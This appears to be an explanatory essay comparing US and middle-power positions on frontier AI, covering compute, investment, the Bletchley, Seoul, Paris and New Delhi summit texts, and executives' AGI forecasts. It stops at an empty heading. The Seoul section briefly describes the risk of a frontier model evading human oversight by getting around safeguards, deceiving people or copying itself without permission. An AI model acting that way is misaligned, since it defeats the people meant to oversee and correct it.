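# How the United States and the middle powers differ over frontier AI

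## Frontier AI, middle powers and the parts of a national posture

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States build most of them, and companies in China build nearly all the rest. Other governments have to assess and respond to a technology that foreign firms control. Writers on AI policy often call the large or rich countries in this position, such as India, France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, "middle powers". Since the first of a series of international AI summits in 2023, their governments and the American government have differed over how capable frontier AI is and will become, how much it matters to national power, and what a government should do about it. Neither side is uniform, and American policy changed between 2023 and 2026.

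### Who builds frontier AI

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier AI as a subset of general-purpose AI, because a model can handle many kinds of task and still be well behind the best. The subset changes with every new release, which is awkward for lawmakers who want a fixed test. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A fixed threshold like this soon becomes outdated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grow at a similar rate, then within a few years a model could pass California's threshold and still be far behind the leading ones.

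The United States is far ahead in compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, leaving roughly 18 percent for all other countries. Customs records show where chips are but reveal little about who controls them. Ownership is just as concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

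Investment is even more lopsided. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, American AI companies took in $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025, about 83 percent of the world total. The gap looks much smaller in the survey's count of "notable" models.

| Country | Notable models, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2025 ($ billion) | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 |
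|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 285.9 | 1,953 |
| China | 30 | 12.4 | 161 |
| South Korea | 5 | 1.8 | 59 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 5.9 | 172 |
| France | 1 | 4.4 | 84 |
| Canada | 1 | 4.3 | 79 |
| India | not listed | 4.1 | 108 |
| Japan | not listed | 1.1 | 56 |

The model column counts notable models, which Epoch AI's staff pick by hand for advancing the state of the art, but also for historical significance or heavy citation, so a listed model may be far from the frontier. South Korea's five, four of them from the electronics group LG, are a sign of serious research but do not put the country at the frontier. By company, Stanford HAI credits OpenAI with 19 notable models in 2025, Google with 12, China's Alibaba with 11 and Anthropic with 7.

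China is the only country besides the United States that hosts frontier developers. The investment figures understate its effort because they leave out state money. Government-run funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. China's main constraint is chips. American export controls, which legally restrict the supply of technology abroad, limit what Chinese manufacturers can make, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute in 2026 as the American designer Nvidia. Still, unlike governments with no frontier developers at home, the Chinese government has developers it can regulate and direct.

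### What makes a middle power

Australia's external affairs minister, Herbert Evatt, used the term "middle powers" at the founding of the United Nations in San Francisco in 1945 for states that "by reason of their resources and geographic position" would be important to security in their part of the world. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, found no consensus definition, accepted thresholds or agreed list of members.

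Scholars have defined middle powers by rank, behaviour or self-description, and each method has problems. During the Cold War, most of the literature defined them by size, power, demography and location, according to a policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS (2026). Ranking requires a cut-off, and cut-offs give odd results. The political scientists Gilley and O'Neil counted the countries ranked roughly tenth to thirtieth on measures of capability, which made Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India great powers. That would exclude most of the countries that AI-policy writers mean by the term. Cooper, Higgott and Nossal instead defined a middle power by its behaviour, as a state that worked through institutions and built consensus on particular problems. But it is hard to think of a state that never does this. Self-description yields a short list, headed by Australia and Canada,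 and depends on what leaders find it useful to call their countries.

A project at Harvard's Belfer Center defines middle powers geopolitically, as countries that have placed themselves between the United States and China "without being entirely formally committed to either". This definition fits India and the Gulf states but seems to exclude Japan and the United Kingdom, which have formal alliances with the United States.

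Writers on AI mostly use "middle power" to mean a country that is important but does not build frontier models. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* applies the term to advanced economies without frontier systems of their own, namely Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published, define middle powers as countries with significant institutional and industrial capacity but no ability to develop frontier AI.

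Schwab and colleagues drop the requirement of economic advancement and define the group purely by position in the AI economy. Their AI middle power hosts no frontier developer, so its government cannot regulate at the point where a company creates a model, but its market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some control over how people use the model. They count a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model above California's 10²⁶ threshold, according to published outside estimates. Their sample has twenty jurisdictions: the European Union; the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe; Canada, Brazil, Peru and Chile in the Americas; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Singapore and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria in Africa; and the United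 Arab Emirates and Israel in the Middle East. Kenya and Nigeria would fail any test of economic weight, but they are included because their legislators have drafted some of the most demanding AI bills in the sample.

Schwab and colleagues also scored each jurisdiction the older way, on a composite of economic weight, defence, resources and compute, diplomacy, democratic institutions and participation in AI governance. Scores ran from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, and they predicted very little about the rules each jurisdiction had written. The researchers conclude that position is the better basis for comparison. Their data show that national weight is a poor predictor, but they cannot show that position is a good one, because every jurisdiction in the sample has the same position and the study did not cover American law.

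The definition by position has a clear advantage for comparing views of frontier AI, though, because it picks out the circumstance that all these governments share and the American government does not: foreign companies decide what the best models can do.

### Hard cases

The United Kingdom is the hardest country to classify under this definition. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, so Britain might well host a frontier developer if the test is read literally. It does not if Google is treated as the developer, as Stanford HAI does when it lists DeepMind's research under the parent company. The second reading seems right for most purposes. The British government has its ordinary powers over the London offices, and ministers can talk to the people who build the models, which is a real advantage over Brazil or Kenya. But an American company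 owns the models and decides when to release them, and an American order to restrict them would presumably bind that company even if British ministers objected.

Ownership is clear in France and Canada, so whether either country has a frontier developer depends on the threshold. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train and release their own general-purpose models, and both fall below 10²⁶ operations on estimated compute. European Union legislators set a threshold for their own purposes at 10²⁵, a tenth as high, so a company between the two figures would count under theirs but not under the higher one. "France has no frontier developer" therefore describes Mistral's position relative to the American leaders in mid-2026, and one large training run could change that, at least formally.

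India is a middle power only in AI. It has the world's largest population, and 108 Indian AI companies received their first funding in 2025, more than in France or Germany, but no company based there trains frontier models. American companies will also own much of the compute being built in India. In December 2025, Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure there, more than four times what private investors put into Indian AI companies that year.

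The United Arab Emirates is the reverse case, a small country with a great deal of capital. Its AI companies attracted $4.2 billion in private investment from 2013 to 2025, about as much as India's did in 2025 alone. But that figure leaves out government-backed funding, which is the Emirates' main strength. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, is a partner in OpenAI's Stargate infrastructure venture. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) opens with a photograph of a model of the Stargate data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates will host a large share of someone else's computing infrastructure, but whether that gives them power depends on who can switch it off.

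Schwab and colleagues include the European Union in their sample, although it is not a country and they also count two of its members, France and Germany, whose binding AI rules come from the Union. It has one of the world's largest markets and can attach conditions to selling there, so it has more influence over foreign developers than any other member of the sample. It is weaker in hardware. The *Compute Forecast* from the scenario project Europe 2031 assumes that Europe will hold about 5 percent of global compute in 2031, a rough projection but in keeping with present figures. The Union also has no single posture. The European Commission, the French president and the German chancellor can each take a different view of frontier AI, so a claim about what "Europe" thinks has to specify whose view it is.

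### Capability, importance and response

A national posture towards frontier AI has three separate parts. The capability judgement covers what the best models can do now and how fast they will improve. The judgement of strategic importance covers how far a country's wealth, security and influence depend on having those models. The response is what the government decides to do.

Suppose a country called Marland has 30 million people, strong engineering firms and no frontier AI developer. Its science adviser reports that by 2030 AI will match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, the level researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the whole cabinet believes it. The industry minister argues that the country's standing hardly depends on the best models, because its factories can get most of the benefit from a free model a year behind the leaders. The defence minister replies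 that a year's lag would leave the power grid open to any attacker with a better model. The two ministers agree about AI's capability but disagree about how important the best models are to Marland. If the defence minister persuades the cabinet, it still has to choose between training a model jointly with Marland's neighbours, negotiating guaranteed access with Washington, and pressing for a treaty that slows everyone down. Ministers who agree about both capability and importance can still disagree about that choice.

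Real advice to governments divides into the same parts. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Sam Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil (2026) treat the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives, as separate variables. If progress is fast but the gap is small, a country without a developer loses little by using an alternative. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has both the incentive and the means to restrict access. They concede that the variables are not fully independent, since a technology that improves mainly through more compute would probably also favour whoever has the most of it. A government's belief about capability therefore influences its view of frontier AI's importance but does not determine it.

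The same holds for the response. Leicht and Ball expect AI to upend the economic strategies of all countries, a very strong view of its importance, and they advise middle powers to concentrate on adapting frontier AI for their governments and economies. Three days after they published in February 2026, Chatham House argued for "sovereign AI" strategies, in which a country influences, develops and deploys the technology in line with its own interests.

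A government's budget therefore does not show what its ministers believe about AI. Ministers who decline to pay for a national model may doubt the technology, think that wide use matters more, or have concluded that they could not compete. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from Brookings, starts from the premise that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone. A minister could accept that premise and still be deeply alarmed about where AI is heading.

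### Governments, companies and publics

Statements that begin "the United States believes" are especially problematic because the most confident American forecasts come from companies. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal reports that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect models to keep improving predictably with size, data and compute. If they are right, superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical. Segal adds that the laboratories hold most of the knowledge about what the models can do, so officials in Washington depend on firms with a commercial interest in the findings for much of their evidence.

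The money is private too. Stanford HAI reports that federal AI contracts and grants totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, which is some 7 percent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone. American spending on frontier AI is therefore good evidence of what investors believe but much weaker evidence of what any administration believes. The interests of government and company can also conflict openly. In 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, Winter-Levy recounts, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign users, an order it later reversed.

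According to Stanford HAI, only 28.3 percent of the American public uses generative AI, which ranks the United States 24th in the world, compared with 61 percent of people in Singapore and 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates. Use is a poor measure of opinion, though, since a person can avoid chatbots because they seem powerful.

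## What governments said and signed at the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Signed statements are more direct evidence of what a government thinks about frontier AI than budgets or usage figures. Governments produced several at four international AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. The United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India, all middle powers, hosted the summits, and each shaped the agenda of its own meeting. (The G7, which met at Evian in 2026, and a separate series of summits on military AI have different members and cover different subjects.) Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describe the series as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park to AI's real-world impact in New Delhi. The documents mostly fit that description, but the hosts had begun to widen the agenda before the American government turned against talk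 of safety.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government called the first summit to identify next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI", according to its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It was concerned about misuse, loss of control and harm to society. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) reports that officials had also encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the meeting.

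Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw "particular safety risks" in frontier models and in some narrower systems that could do similar harm. They thought people might misuse frontier models, or the models might not act as people intended. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

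That is strong wording for a diplomatic text, but it gives no probability or date. A minister who expected a catastrophe by 2030 could sign it, and so could one who thought a catastrophe unlikely but worth some research. The governments agreed, at least on paper, that nobody fully understood what the most capable models could do, and gave this as one reason for concern.

The rest of the declaration covers more than frontier risk. It opens with AI's benefits and has passages on bias, privacy, the digital divide and help for developing countries. The governments also endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. On frontier risk, they set themselves the tasks of building a shared scientific understanding and developing risk-based policies at home, which could differ from country to country. They set no deadline for either task but planned to meet again in 2024.

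The United States, China, India, France, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates were among the endorsers, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. So in late 2023 Washington and the middle powers did not visibly disagree over whether frontier AI was dangerous.

On the second day, a smaller group made up of the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and France's Mistral, and issued the statement in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The group did not include China or India. Four major developers agreed at the summit to let the new British AI Safety Institute test models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico found in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute access.

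### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the second summit and widened its agenda beyond safety to include innovation and inclusivity. Leaders called the three "interrelated goals". The summit produced two main government texts, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both.

The Seoul Declaration, the leaders' text, is the better known and the less specific. The European Union and ten countries signed it: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same group had backed the Bletchley testing statement. They mentioned frontier AI only to recognise its developers' "particular responsibility" and to note what the companies had promised. In an annex, they agreed to build a network among their AI safety institutes, the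 public bodies that test models and study their risks.

The next day, 27 countries and the European Union signed a Ministerial Statement describing two ways a frontier model could pose severe risks. It could give meaningful help to non-state actors trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons. Or it could evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The signatories planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which such risks would be severe without countermeasures, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

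No later summit text is as concrete about frontier risk as the Seoul statement. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed it, which suggests that rich countries with large AI industries are not the only ones to have taken these scenarios seriously. China is on neither list of signatories, although its officials attended and joined the safety discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which like China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign in Seoul either.

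The companies promised more than the governments did. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the pledges in an archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen firms. Nine are American, one, Zhipu, is Chinese, and six come from middle powers: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

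Each company agreed to assess its frontier models for risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each would also set its own thresholds, the levels of risk it would consider intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it chose them. If a company could not keep a model below its thresholds, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each would publish all this in a safety framework by the French summit.

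This was a real constraint on paper, but the companies still make the crucial judgements. They choose their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and decide whether a model has crossed one. Compliance has also been uneven. The number of signatories grew to twenty, by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's count, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve developers. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports that several signatories still had not published a framework by the time of the New Delhi summit. Even so, legislators have used the published frameworks as a reference when writing laws.

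### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-organiser, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. The organisers wanted public-interest AI, wider access and visible results. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* said that people around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI services. The organisers also hoped to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". That phrase sounds like a comment on Bletchley Park, though they were writing about public understanding of AI in general.

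The summit's statement, in the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), does not mention frontier AI. Its priorities are access, openness, jobs, environmental sustainability, avoiding market concentration and coordinating international governance. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and said they would keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" (roughly, the reliability of news and public debate). The statement names no other specific danger from AI models. It also does not mention thresholds for severe risk, although ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals on them by this date.

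The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye also did not sign, although they had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Some press reports gave a higher total, perhaps because of late additions. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, for example, gave 64.

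Britain and the United States both refused to sign the statement, but they seem to have had different reasons. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, told Reuters that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. HCAMag reported that Britain thought the statement had too little practical content on global governance. The American government gave no immediate explanation, but Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit had shown that the administration was suspicious of AI governance in general. He told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

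Three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, the United States declined to sign the Paris statement. It had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and both Seoul texts under Joe Biden, so the reversal followed a change of president. That change does not explain why the statement leaves out frontier AI, because the French and Indian organisers had planned a summit about access and public benefit. If American negotiators did ask for frontier risk to be kept out of the text, its omission was not enough to persuade the United States to sign.

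In Paris, companies made few new promises about safety. The frameworks they had pledged in Seoul were due, but the organisers focused on energy and public benefit. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), leading firms joined a coalition for sustainable AI, and the International Energy Agency took charge of a new observatory on AI's energy use.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and was the first in the series held in the Global South. The Indian government wanted what it called "demonstrable impact", and organised panels on using AI in finance, health care and farming. It also wanted investment, and announced infrastructure pledges of more than $250 billion, according to IAPS.

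Negotiators had settled the wording of the declaration well before the leaders arrived. A draft dated 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final text only in grammar and spelling. The summit's most prominent document is therefore weak evidence of what leaders discussed there. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration's release slipped from Friday to late on Saturday, but whatever caused the delay did not change the substance.

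The official text, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers seven subjects: access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. The words "frontier", "risk", "safety", "governance" and "regulation" do not appear in it, and "voluntary" appears ten times. Most of the named outcomes are platforms, charters and playbooks, such as a Trusted AI Commons for sharing testing tools and a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The endorsers mostly "take note" of these or "recognize" them.

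The official list of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. Published totals vary mainly because governments kept joining. The total rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list includes the United States, China and the United Kingdom but not Nigeria or South Africa, a notable gap for a summit meant to give developing countries a larger voice.

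In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, AI companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI, so that governments could study its effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* names eleven participants. Four are Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). The other seven (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had also made the Seoul commitments.

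Suppose one of those seven companies trains a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and finds that no safeguard reliably stops the model from doing so. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should not release the model, and should stop developing it if it cannot reduce the risk. The New Delhi commitments would not require the company to do anything about the risk, only to report on how people use its products and to test how well the model works in languages such as Hindi or Swahili.

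IAPS calls this a retreat from Seoul. That is fair as a comparison of what companies were asked for at each summit, but the newer promises did not cancel the older ones, and the newer ones address a problem that matters a great deal to India. A health ministry cannot use a company's threshold for biological weapons to judge whether a chatbot gives sound advice in Tamil. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) consider the language pledge the first of its kind and the product of years of research and advocacy, but acknowledge that it is not binding. The summit's weakness is that it added nothing on severe risks when several companies had not yet kept their earlier promises about them.

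### The texts side by side

| Text | Endorsers | United States | United Kingdom | China | India | Uses of "frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, EU | yes | yes | yes | yes | 8 |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries, EU | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries, EU | yes | yes | no | yes | 13 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | no | no | yes | yes | 0 |
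| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, EU, one UN agency | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

Word counts are a crude measure because the texts differ in length and purpose, but a closer reading supports the same conclusion. At Bletchley Park, governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they wrote nearly the same sentence but replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and no longer called the work urgent: "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

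The New Delhi preamble nonetheless calls the arrival of AI "an inflection point in the trajectory of technological evolution", which is at least as grand as anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The main change was in governments' shared aims, which went from studying and containing the dangers of the best models in 2023 to spreading the benefits of AI in general by 2026. These documents don't show whether governments' private estimates of frontier capability also changed. The company executives who spoke in New Delhi had not lowered their own estimates, and some talked of AGI within a few years.

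### The American position in New Delhi

The American delegation in New Delhi endorsed the declaration in the same week that its leader, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, added that the administration had said so many times. He credited Vance with trying in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He welcomed the summits' change of emphasis since then but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic, because forums such as the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

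Kratsios argued that fear had kept nuclear power from fulfilling its promise for decades and could do the same to AI. He also argued that central control in the name of safety would make it easier to use AI for tyranny, and that rules focused on "speculative risks" protect established firms from competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. In his view, AI policy should be local, with rules for particular uses and sectors.

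The point about established firms is serious, since a large company can afford safety paperwork that would put a small one out of business. But all of these arguments are about the drawbacks of precaution. Apart from using the word "speculative", Kratsios did not address whether the dangers are real. The nuclear comparison is also an odd choice for an opponent of global governance, because nuclear power has had an international inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, since the 1950s. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the most prominent call for global oversight by an American at the New Delhi summit when he suggested creating a similar body for AI, which would oversee his own company.

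Kratsios offered trade in place of governance. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists a programme to include foreign firms in American export packages, a technology branch of the Peace Corps, new financing through the World Bank and American agencies, and work on standards for AI agents. He presented these measures as a route to "real AI sovereignty", a phrase that meant other things to the Indian and French governments.

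The differences between the Paris and New Delhi texts help explain why the same US administration refused to sign the first and endorsed the second. The Paris signatories called for coordination in international governance and committed to starting the United Nations dialogue that Kratsios later criticised. They also warned against market concentration, which in AI mostly means American companies, and gave prominence to inequality and the environment, while Kratsios counted climate and equity among the "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". The New Delhi text leaves out the governance language and the warning about concentration. Its emphasis on affordable access and wide adoption suits a government that wants to sell AI abroad. The administration gave no immediate reason for its refusal in Paris, so this explanation is an inference from the two texts and the two speeches.

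### What a signature proves

A government's signature on one of these documents shows only that it found the text acceptable, which is a low bar when the text is not binding. The United States and the middle powers could all sign the New Delhi Declaration because it required nothing of any of them. Cuba, Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine also endorsed it. That list is plainly not evidence of a common view of frontier AI, and the signatures of Washington and its allies should be read with the same caution.

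Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration after refusing to sign the Paris statement. If Keir Starmer's government refused the Paris statement because it had too little practical content on global governance, it should have liked the New Delhi Declaration even less, because that text does not address global governance at all. The decision to endorse it was probably more about diplomacy than AI. Perhaps ministers did not want to offend India, or had more to lose by standing apart once Washington had signed.

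It is also hard to tell from India's record what its government believes. In May 2024 an Indian minister signed a statement in Seoul about models that deceive people and copy themselves without permission. Less than two years later, India hosted a summit whose declaration doesn't mention risk. The Indian government may have changed its mind about those scenarios. It may never have given them much weight, and signed because nearly everyone else was signing. Or it may still find them plausible, but have decided that its own summit should be about development.

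Refusals to sign are more informative than signatures, because staying out of a popular statement hurts a government diplomatically. But readers still need the government's explanation to interpret a refusal. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the same document in Paris, and anyone who saw only the list of signatories would have assumed they held the same position.

A summit text is better judged by whether it gives someone a specific task and a date. The Seoul company commitments did, so outsiders could see that several firms had missed the deadline. The testing agreement at Bletchley Park was specific enough for a journalist to find, six months later, that most of the companies had not complied. It is difficult to imagine a similar check on the New Delhi Declaration, in which governments took note of a voluntary charter but did not agree to do anything further.

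### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo (2026) reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the plan in New Delhi and that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. In August 2026 the Swiss government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and put Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of meeting the summit's objectives. The budget is nearly six million francs, and sponsors are to have no influence, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

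The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The second brings the word "safe" back into a host's stated aims, but "safe" here describes how people use AI, and neither priority refers to frontier models or the companies that build them.

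## How governments judge what frontier AI can do

A government could endorse the New Delhi Declaration whatever it privately expected of frontier AI. Anton Leicht, who co-wrote *The Race Worth Winning*, left the summit convinced that most governments expect far too little of the technology. Leicht's *The Delhi Gap* describes an energetic but shallow trade show that hundreds of thousands of people attended and, in the same place, a serious meeting about advanced AI that almost nobody joined except the AI companies and the American delegation.

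### The Delhi Gap

According to Leicht, most of those present thought that frontier models had stopped improving much or soon would. They also thought that the profits would go to whoever spread AI through the economy, and that a "good enough" domestic model would do for nearly every purpose. They therefore based their strategies on AI much like today's. The frontier companies, some of the American delegation and a few policy specialists from middle powers instead expected most of AI's effects to come from systems not yet built.

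Only the belief in a plateau is strictly about capability, while the other two are about importance. Leicht treats all three as a package, though he concedes that the majority's view is hard to describe in detail.

His evidence is what he saw and heard. He did not count delegations or interview a sample of officials, and he names no government that held the view he criticises. Dean Ball, his co-author, reports hearing similar claims in New Delhi, but they had come to promote the same report, so Ball is hardly an independent witness. Other visitors had different impressions. Bhatt and Shulman (2026), in *We Need to Talk About Institutions*, recall "many of the familiar debates about scaling laws and frontier benchmarks", which suggests that more than one small group was discussing the frontier. Some attendees told NBC News, in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*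 (2026), that they saw fewer senior policymakers than at earlier summits, although at least twenty heads of state and government came. A survey that asked officials in many countries the same dated question would be much better evidence than memories of a conference.

### The forecasts in New Delhi

The companies' side of the gap is easier to document because three chief executives made public forecasts. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". He added that, if OpenAI was right, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports both remarks.

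On 18 February, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI "five to eight years" away, according to IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026). The next day he said "maybe within the next five years", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026). Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science* (2026) reports his reservation that current systems lack continual learning. Developers train a model and then release it "kind of frozen", he said, so it can't keep learning from experience.

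In a speech reproduced in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said there were "only a small number of years" before models surpassed most people at most cognitive tasks. He called the result "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a large number of AI agents that could coordinate faster than any human organisation.

The three men forecast different levels of AI capability, with dates from about 2028 to 2034. Amodei's standard, better than most people at most tasks, is the lowest. Superintelligence is the highest, and Altman gave it the earliest date. All three hedged, and there is no agreed test for any of these levels, so officials have no way to tell which forecasts have been met.

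The predicted dates for AGI have also moved. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis now expects it in two to three years. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, and it changed a great deal in 2026. But an estimate that falls from as much as eight years to as little as two within months is a poor basis for a ten-year national plan.

### What officials said

If the American delegation understood what was coming, as Leicht claims, its leader, Michael Kratsios, did not say so in his speech. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence. He called adoption "the critical bottleneck" and named two obstacles to it in the United States, uncertainty about regulation and a lack of public trust. He promised a revolution in human history but gave no date and described no future system. He called the dangers he referred to "speculative".

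Kratsios's remarks were more cautious than Altman's forecast of superintelligence in a couple of years. An Indian or French official could have delivered most of the passage on adoption. Unlike the sceptics, though, Kratsios wanted countries to adopt the best technology available and never suggested that progress at the frontier was ending, a difference that matters to Leicht. The widest public disagreement over capability in New Delhi was still between the companies and all the governments, including Washington.

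Leicht's claim about "some members" of the delegation could still be true. The White House lists Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg and Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt as members of the delegation, and officials often say more in private than in public. But Leicht does not name the people he means, so nobody else can check the claim. Ball also faults his own country, calling the neglect of powerful AI "a domestic failing, too".

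The middle powers also differ among themselves. Two months before the summit, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute, exists to test the best models, so Britain at least was paying attention to them. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran (2026) dispute that India left frontier risks behind. Balaraman Ravindran co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, so he was defending his own work, but he also knew what the group had discussed.

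Some of what Leicht took as doubt about AI's capability may have been realism about money. Brookings researchers found that many panelists in New Delhi recognised the scale a foundation model requires and preferred to focus on specific national needs, such as support for more languages.

### The case for doubt

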